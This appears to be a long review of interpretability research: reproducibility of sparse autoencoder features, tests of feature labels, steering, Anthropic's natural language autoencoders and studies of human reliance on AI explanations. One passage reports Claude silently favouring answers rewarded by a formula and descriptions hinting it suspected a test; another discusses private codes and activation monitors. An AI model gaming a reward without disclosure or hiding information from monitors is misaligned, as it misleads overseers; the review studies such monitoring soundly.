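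First letters are easy to check because everyone knows which words start with S. If a feature for deception similarly failed to activate on some examples, researchers would have no list of correct answers to compare it with, and they might take its inactivity as evidence that a model was being honest.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts can learn substantially different features. This is evidence against the idea that an SAE's dictionary describes the model's own features, because training a new one should then produce the same features.

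In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, in the same order, each with 16,384 features of which 64 could be active at once. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. Training for longer lowered this last share only to about 8%.

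The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them damaged the copies and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

The unstable features were not just noise, however, because together those from one run covered much the same region of the space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane had only about a 25% chance of being found again. Each run found the plane but divided it into different features, much as training word2vec can produce vectors in any orientation. This may not explain every unstable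 feature in a real model.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Their criterion was stricter than that of Gerasimov and colleagues. The encoder and decoder directions both had to match the same feature in the reference, each with a cosine above 0.7. These are the shares of features that met it in Gemma 2 2B:

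| Training tokens | BatchTopK | Older design with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of activations instead of in each activation. With 25 to 50 million tokens, the copies were already nearly as accurate as the reference's, so an accurate copy does not guarantee that the features are reproducible. More data did not reliably reduce absorption.

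Looser matches can be misleading. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner in the reference for 67% of BatchTopK features, but the features often pointed in quite different directions from their partners. In one moderately similar pair from the older design, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a closely matched pair, both features responded to comparisons, such as words followed by "than".

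Even the strict figures may be too high. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the two runs began from the same random values. Runs that differed in their starting values as well as their amount of data would probably agree less. The reference is also only one run, so a match with it doesn't show that either dictionary is correct.

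One remedy is to keep only the features that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reproduced activations about as accurately as an ordinary SAE.

Checking whether features reappear across runs can also expose ones that only look meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. A language model still wrote convincing descriptions of many of the resulting features, but few of the features reappeared in other runs.

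## Testing whether a feature's label is right

A person or a language model labels a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) after reading some of the texts in which the feature was active. People who use the feature later will mostly rely on that label, so it helps to know how a label can be wrong.

Suppose a feature has the label "watermelon". There are four different things to check:

| Question | Usual test | What the test can miss |
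|---|---|---|
| Do the texts where the feature is active look alike? | People look for an intruder among them | Whether "watermelon" is the right name for what they share |
| Can someone who has only the label tell where the feature is active? | A judge reads the label and makes predictions about new texts | Mistakes that are rare in the test but common in ordinary text |
| Is the feature active on everything the label covers? | Researchers write new texts about watermelons and run the model on them | Whether the feature is also active on other things |
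| Does changing the feature change the output as the label implies? | Researchers strengthen or remove the feature | When the feature is normally active |

A feature that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. For example, a feature that was active on a random half of all mentions of watermelons would do perfectly on the intruder test, because every example that activated it would mention watermelons. But anyone who used it to find mentions of watermelons would miss half of them.

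### Spotting the text that does not belong

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the word intrusion test to SAE features. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. The feature is active in four of them, and the tokens that activate it are highlighted. The fifth passage activates other features but not this one. It has random tokens highlighted so that it doesn't stand out. The test doesn't require a written label. In a test that does, a low score could mean either that the feature is unclear or that a clear feature has a bad label.

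They used SAEs from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, and judged the passages themselves. On 56 features, they found the intruder 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. People who build SAEs have practice in reading such passages, so others might do worse. The scores for single features are rough, because each comes from about 10 to 20 attempts. With ten attempts, a feature whose true accuracy is 65% will score 80% or more about a quarter of the time.

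Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same test ranked the features much as the human scores did (rank correlation 0.85). It usually found fewer intruders than people did, so it wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for them to see. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged only 27%. A strong language model can therefore replace human judges when researchers need to rank many features, at least when the features are as simple as SmolLM2's.

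The test also shows whether a feature means the same thing when it is weakly active. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher on the strongest examples than on the weakest. In another version, the feature was active in all five passages, but much more weakly in one. If features were simply on or off, a model could only guess which passage was the weak one. Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. A label based only on the strongest examples may therefore not fit the weak ones, which are often far more numerous.

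### Patterns that depend on which texts one searches

In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi, who had earlier led the work on gender bias in word vectors, and colleagues at Google described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. They took single numbers in BERT's activations and listed the sentences that produced the highest values for each. These sentences often had an obvious theme. But when they did the same with a different collection of texts, the top sentences for the same number often had a different theme that was just as obvious.

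Someone who searches only one collection of text can become confident of a label that is half right when a number depends on two properties at once. Suppose the number rises both with sport and with the past tense. Nearly every sentence in a collection of football reports is about sport, so the top sentences stand out only for their tense, and the searcher would conclude that the number tracks the past tense. If they had searched history books instead, where nearly every sentence is in the past tense, they would have concluded that it tracks sport.

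People can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real theme. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a neuron in an image model that researchers often cite as having no single theme because it responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, reinterpreted it as a detector of pointy objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

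Cammarata then sampled 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL with the help of current AI tools. These neurons are units inside the feed-forward steps, and the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so their axes are not arbitrary in the way word2vec's are. He estimated that about 70% of the sample had one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90%, although thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and the 90% do not measure the same thing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

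A broader label will always fit more examples. "Objects", for instance, would fit foxes and cars too. "Pointy objects" is better because it also excludes things, such as the snail's shell. Testing a label properly means using it to predict both where a feature will be active and where it won't.

### Automatic labels

A dictionary can contain millions of features, far too many for people to label. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI therefore had one language model label the neurons of another, and researchers now do the same for SAE features. They run a large collection of texts through the model, gather passages in which a feature is active, and ask a language model to summarise what they have in common. A second language model, the judge, then gets the label and some new passages, but not the feature's activity. As Paulo and Belrose explain, there are three common ways to score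 its predictions:

- In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real strengths.
- In detection, the judge says whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and says whether the feature is active on those tokens.

These methods can score the same label differently. Suppose a feature labeled "melons" is active only on the word "watermelon", and the passage is "We ate watermelon and honeydew". The judge predicts a strength of 10 for "watermelon" and "honeydew" and 0 for the other three words. The real strengths are 10 for "watermelon" and 0 for everything else, so the simulation score is 0.61. In detection, the judge's answer is correct because the feature is active somewhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the judge's answer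 is correct if "watermelon" is highlighted and wrong if "honeydew" is.

Detection can show that the label "melons" is too broad only if the test includes a passage that mentions other melons but no watermelons. Such passages are rare in a random sample of texts, so the label could get a nearly perfect score.

### When 90% accuracy means being wrong 99% of the time

Most features are active on very few tokens, and a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens hides this. Suppose the judge is right about 90% of each kind, and the feature is active on one token in 1,000. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the feature is active on 1,000, and the judge finds 900 of them. It is inactive on the other 999,000, and the judge wrongly marks 99,900 of those. The share of its positive predictions that are right is

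$$\frac{0.9\times 0.001}{0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.999}\approx 0.009$$

or less than 1%. The feature is inactive in more than 99% of the places where the label says it should be active.

Predictions about whole passages are less affected. If the feature's activity is spread evenly through the text, about 3.1% of 32-token passages contain at least one active token. If a judge is 90% accurate both on passages with an active token and on those without one, about 23% of the passages it picks will contain one.

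The judge would have to wrongly mark fewer than one in 1,000 inactive tokens as active for half its positive predictions about single tokens to be right. A small test can't measure a rate that low. A judge that makes no mistakes on 100 inactive tokens could still have an error rate of 3%, and then 97% of its positive predictions in ordinary text would be wrong. Researchers can test the judge better by using ordinary text, with active and inactive tokens in their natural proportions, or by choosing inactive passages that nearly fit the label.

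A much harder test is to replace the real strengths of all the features with strengths predicted from their labels, and see whether the model still works. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results. One reason may be that so few features are active at once. If 32 of a dictionary's 16,000 features are active at each token, a judge that wrongly marked 10% of the inactive ones as active would switch on about 1,600 wrong features per token.

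### Scores that change with the procedure

Even a careful score may not be repeatable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features at a time from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how well each feature kept its score with the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

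The variance between features measures how much their scores really differ, and the variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes when researchers repeat the procedure. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. Near 0, a feature's score on one run says almost nothing about its score on the next. These are the results for Apertus-8B:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
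|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, as one would hope. Drawing different examples from the same texts changed the scores so much that the ten best features from two draws overlapped about as often as they would by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the label's wording changed.

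A score can change with the texts for good reason, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two general collections of mostly web text. An ICC can also be low because the features are all about equally good, which leaves few real differences to detect. The low figures show that one score from one draw is a poor basis for choosing a particular feature to monitor or steer, but they don't show that most labels are wrong.

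Averages were steadier, with the average detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, but the differences between SAE designs were also small. For simulation on the same model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and SAE design for less than 7%. If two research groups label their features differently, a gap between their average scores may have nothing to do with their SAEs.

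### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random. The feature labels got automatic scores similar to those for trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues also found features with convincing descriptions in a version of GPT-2 with random weights.

The labels in such cases can be accurate. A network with random weights still gives "watermelon" and "tractor" different vectors, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "watermelon". A judge can use the label "watermelon" to predict the feature's activity perfectly. But the regularity comes from the input text, and the model has not learned anything about fruit.

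A high label score does not show that a model learned the feature in training. Researchers have to compare the score with one from the same network before training, just as they compare results on analogy tests with results from shuffled pairs. The comparison is most useful for features that depend on context, because an untrained network can distinguish words, but we shouldn't expect it to give similar activations for a polite refusal and a rude one.

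### Features that miss what their labels cover

Looking only at texts where a feature is active doesn't show where it should have been active but wasn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages in which a feature was active and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. They ran the new passages through the model they were studying and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share in which it was active.

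The instructions for writing new passages deliberately left out the feature's label. In early trials, including an automatically generated label made the passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were often too general. The sensitivity score therefore measures how reliably a feature activates on texts like its own examples. The feature may activate less reliably across all the texts that an overly broad label describes.

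Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of those tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these high-scoring features, 82 (6%) were active in half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 (under 2%) that were active in a fifth or fewer. So a good label score usually goes with good coverage but doesn't guarantee it. Across all the features tested, the correlation between label score and coverage was only 0.24.

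The language model that wrote the passages might have caused the failures. To check this, people compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failed passages as unrelated.

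Features that are rare or need a long context may do worse. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features they sampled from this dictionary, either because too few examples appeared in two million tokens or because the feature was no longer active once they shortened its examples. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases.

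A monitor based on a "harmful requests" feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss half of the requests that resemble the feature's known examples, and perhaps more of those phrased in unusual ways.

### Changing a feature to see what happens

Researchers can also test a label by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations:

$$x_{\text{steered}}=x+\alpha\,m\,v$$

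Here *v* is the direction, *m* is usually the greatest strength the feature reaches on ordinary text, and α sets how strongly to steer the model. If the label is "cake", the model should start to write about cake while still producing fluent sentences that follow the user's instructions.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to see whether SAEs with better labels were also better for steering. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instructions and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

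The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between SAEs' label scores and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that in 65% of all possible pairs of SAEs, the one with the better labels was also better for steering. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. It disappeared when Wang and colleagues steered only with the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word.

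The 0.30 comes from comparing whole dictionaries, so it doesn't measure how often a well-labelled feature fails to steer. Such a failure also wouldn't prove that the label was wrong. A feature might be active when the user's question mentions watermelons without affecting whether the model writes about them. The label would then be right about when the feature is active but misleading about what it does.

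Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that observing when features are active generally isn't enough to determine what happens when someone changes them. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers that are always equal in ordinary text. One model uses only the first number to choose its answer, and another uses only the second in the same way. The two models give the same answers on all ordinary text, but adding 1 to the first number changes only the first model's answer.

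Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that ranked features by how they varied with the answer put one feature first and another 23rd. Removing the top feature hardly changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards because it was so clear.

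Researchers who have access to a model's weights can do better by calculating its gradient, a list of numbers that gives the slope of the output in every direction at the current activation. For a small change Δ to the activation, the output *F* changes by about

$$F(x+\Delta)-F(x)\approx\Delta\cdot\nabla F(x)$$

Guo and colleagues removed features one at a time. When a removal changed the model's score for the answer, this formula correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for linear probes. The probes may have done worse partly because they read only the last position in the text, so they predict no change when a feature is active only at earlier positions. A gradient can show which features are worth testing by removal, but it doesn't provide a label.

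### Reading a feature from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) analyze features without using example texts. They compare a feature's encoder direction with the model's input vectors to find the tokens that should activate it. They also compare its decoder direction with the output vectors, as in the logit lens, to find the tokens it should make more likely.

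For one feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, the top output tokens included freezer, refrigeration, ice and chilled. For another, they were mostly variants of "ex", such as EX and exh. Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a clear token meaning if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and vectors and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. The exact share depends on the thresholds, which they set at the median values for one layer of each model.

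They then removed features from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the lists predicted what removal would do. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, removing a feature with a clear token meaning changed the score of its top token more than removing a feature without one did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for features with a clear token meaning and at most 0.13 for those without. The two features in each comparison were active at the same position and had the same size, so the difference was not simply due to removing a larger feature.

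This test gives better evidence about a feature's effects than a summary of example texts does, but it works only for features that promote a few related tokens. A feature for sarcasm would probably fail it, because sarcastic sentences can contain almost any words. Other features may affect which earlier words the model attends to, which a list of tokens would not show.

### Checking the SAE before its labels

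Even perfect labels would be of little use if the SAE left out most of what the model relies on. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's copies and work out a guaranteed limit on the original model's prediction error:

$$R(M)\le R(h)+\epsilon+\Delta\,\eta$$

*R(M)* is the average error of the original model, and *R(h)* is the average error of the model with the copies, restricted to features that appeared in a calibration sample. ε is the average change in error that the copies cause. The last term is ηΔ, where η is the chance that a new text needs a feature outside the sample and Δ is the largest possible difference in error. Further terms allow for the limited amount of test data.

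They count the SAE as certified if the limit is lower than the error of a model that gives every token the same probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B. This test should be very easy to pass, since the model's real error is about 5.3 bits. Even so, the SAEs for layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not pass with any amount of data. With the copies from layer 16, the model predicted the same next token as before only 18% of the time. The layer 30 SAE passed, and with its copies the model predicted the same token 67% of the time.

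A user could reasonably refuse to draw conclusions from an SAE that fails this test. But passing is not evidence that the labels are right, because shuffling all the labels in a dictionary would not change the certificate. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do not claim otherwise.

### Translating activations into text

Instead of labelling features one by one, researchers can train a language model to describe a whole activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two copies of Claude. One copy, *V*, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other, *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training makes this error as small as possible:

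$$\text{loss}=|x-R(V(x))|^2$$

An introduction to the method, Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, explains this design. People can't mark a description as right or wrong because no one knows what the activation really contains, but they can check how well the activation can be rebuilt from the description. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

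The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, such as one in which the number of commas carried the information. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of texts and penalised *V* for drifting too far from its normal writing. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French. None of these changes made the rebuilt activations much worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

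The descriptions still contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check important claims by other methods.

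One such check is to edit a description and use the change to steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and used *R* to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

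The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty. Steering with this change made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector did, although the edit contained no request for an odd number.

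Descriptions can also lead researchers to evidence they can check directly. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the user were a native speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

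Claims about what a model believes are harder to verify. The descriptions sometimes suggested that Claude suspected a test, even when it had not written this. The researchers could not check the suspicion directly, so they varied how realistic the test was. More realistic versions produced fewer such descriptions. Of 50 transcripts from ordinary use of Anthropic's coding tool, only two were flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests.

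Anthropic's interpretability team is now working less on a complete account of how models work and more on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly, such as natural language autoencoders.

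## Whether readable models and explanations lead people to rely on AI correctly

An accurately labeled feature helps a user only if it leads to better decisions. Researchers have only recently begun to test displays of a chatbot's activations, so most of the evidence comes from simpler systems, such as formulas that predict prices, and from explanations shown next to an AI's answer.

### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

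Researchers still build on John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of trust in automation, as Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) do in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is behaviour, such as giving a patient the dose a program recommends. A nurse might distrust the program but follow it anyway because the ward is busy.

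Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, but it is useful only if the user trusts right answers more than wrong ones. If a system is right in 70 of 100 cases and a user rates every answer as 70% trustworthy, the user's average trust matches the system's accuracy, but the user can't tell which 30 answers to reject.

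Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, for example by asking people how far they agree with "I trust this AI's suggestions". To measure reliance, they have to record decisions. For yes-or-no questions, they can count how many of the AI's right answers people follow, and how many of its wrong ones. For numerical estimates, they can measure how far a person's final estimate $u_2$ is from the model's prediction $m$. If they also know the person's first estimate $u_1$, they can calculate the weight of advice:

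$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Suppose a model values a flat at $1.4 million. Ana first guesses $1.0 million and then moves to $1.3 million, so her weight of advice is 0.75. Ben guesses $1.3 million and doesn't change his mind, so his is 0. Both final guesses are $100,000 below the model's valuation, but only Ana relied on the model.

### How reliance can rise without better decisions

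In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, an AI gives the right answer in 80. Without an explanation, people follow 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, they follow 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
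| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 5 = 77 |

People now agree with the AI in 87 cases instead of 72, but they make only one more correct decision, and overreliance has nearly doubled. Someone who followed every AI answer would have made 80 correct decisions.

Whether the explanation helps at all depends on how good the AI is. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and people follow a share *r* of its right answers and a share *q* of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

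$$p\,r+(1-p)(1-q)$$

With the same rates and an AI that is right 60% of the time, the explanation would lower accuracy from 72% to 64%. It would leave accuracy unchanged if the AI were right about 78% of the time. A study that reports only trust, or only how often people agree with the AI, can't show whether an explanation raised or lowered accuracy.

### Models that people can see through

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Participants saw either how much each input added to the price or only the prediction. Everyone saw the same facts about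 the same apartments, and the predictions were the same for all but one apartment, so almost any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see a two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ten ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people whose model used a hidden eight-input formula. Following the model more closely would have helped, because people's estimates were less accurate than the model's on average.

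The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

The other two experiments suggest that people with visible formulas corrected the model's mistakes less well because they may have been too busy with the formula to notice an odd number of bathrooms. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Their weight of advice, which measures how far they moved from their own estimate toward the model's, was about the same whether they had the visible two-input formula or the hidden eight-input one, but people with visible formulas corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing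 out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of the visible formulas essentially disappeared. In the first two experiments, people with the visible eight-input formula, who had the most to read, also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

These experiments measured people's decisions, which can differ from their stated confidence. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-input formula than in the hidden eight-input one (by 0.25 on a five-point scale), but they didn't follow it more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

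### What data scientists miss

The apartment experiments used members of the public, and experts might do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each also had one of two popular tools. One builds its predictions by adding up a separate curve for each input, so people can look at the curves. The other, SHAP, takes an existing model and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

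The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The charts then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned it. One wasn't sure why 38 mattered so much, but accepted it because the explanation showed it clearly. On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. They all used a tool, so we can't know from this experiment whether the tools made them better or worse at finding problems.

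Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate the explanations as less reasonable, and they considered the model about as ready to deploy as the others did. Roughly two thirds of all respondents rated it as ready. The survey tested whether people could read the charts, but it asked only for their opinion on deployment, so no one had to use a model and live with the results.

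### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone could still be more accurate than people working with it. In one of the earlier studies, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, people working with the AI 75% of the time, and the AI alone 87% of the time.

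Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer (for reviews) or a short written argument (for logic questions).

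On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People working with the AI got 89% right when they saw only its confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights for its answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, they tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were so obvious that people learned to rely on it less.

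The researchers also tried showing people the case for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews but didn't become significantly more accurate. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews about which it was least confident, so disagreeing with it could improve accuracy only on the other seven.

Participants made decisions, and their pay depended on accuracy. Every group with AI help also saw the confidence score, so the test doesn't show that explanations are useless compared with a bare answer. But the score is a single number, much easier to read than an explanation, so an explanation ought to add something to justify the extra effort of reading it.

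### Higher ratings of trust and understanding

Two experiments from 2026 measured only what people said. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to assess an AI that looked for melanoma in pictures of skin. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each participant saw 15 predictions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map of the areas that influenced the result. Some participants first learned about the system's limits, for example that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the prediction.

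People who had received this warning rated their trust in the predictions at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who had received the least information. Ventura and colleagues also compared the ratings with six measures of the system's actual performance. The two groups' calibration differed significantly on only three of the six.

Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either. Only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants couldn't learn from the system's mistakes.

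Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the system's performance on the 15 cases that person saw. Different participants saw different sets of cases, and the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, compared with about 3% for the information people received. The researchers conclude that people picked up on how good the predictions were, but calibration would have varied between sets even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70. The set accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is weaker evidence that people noticed how good the predictions were.

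Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained seven AI systems, such as one that predicts credit risk and one that finds faults in circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart with and without a text in which the language model GPT-5.6 Sol explained it. On five-point scales, the text raised people's average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and of their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Those who had rarely used such charts gained the most.

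People whose sense of understanding rose also tended to report more trust, but the researchers didn't test that understanding and accept that it could be an illusion. The texts may also have raised trust in ways that didn't depend on understanding the heat maps. The one for circuit boards, for example, mentioned that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gives even someone who can't read a heat map a reason to trust the system. Adding the text increased the time people spent on a page by only about 5%, so many of them may have skimmed it.

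### When checking is worth the trouble

In both experiments, participants could give a high rating without checking anything. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely evaluate explanations one by one, and instead decide roughly how competent the AI is and then follow or ignore it out of habit. The mere presence of an explanation can make the AI seem competent.

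To interrupt this habit, Buçinca and colleagues made people do some thinking first. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. These are the results for picking out the ingredient:

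| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think reduced overreliance, but people without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. So some people probably rejected good suggestions as well as bad ones.

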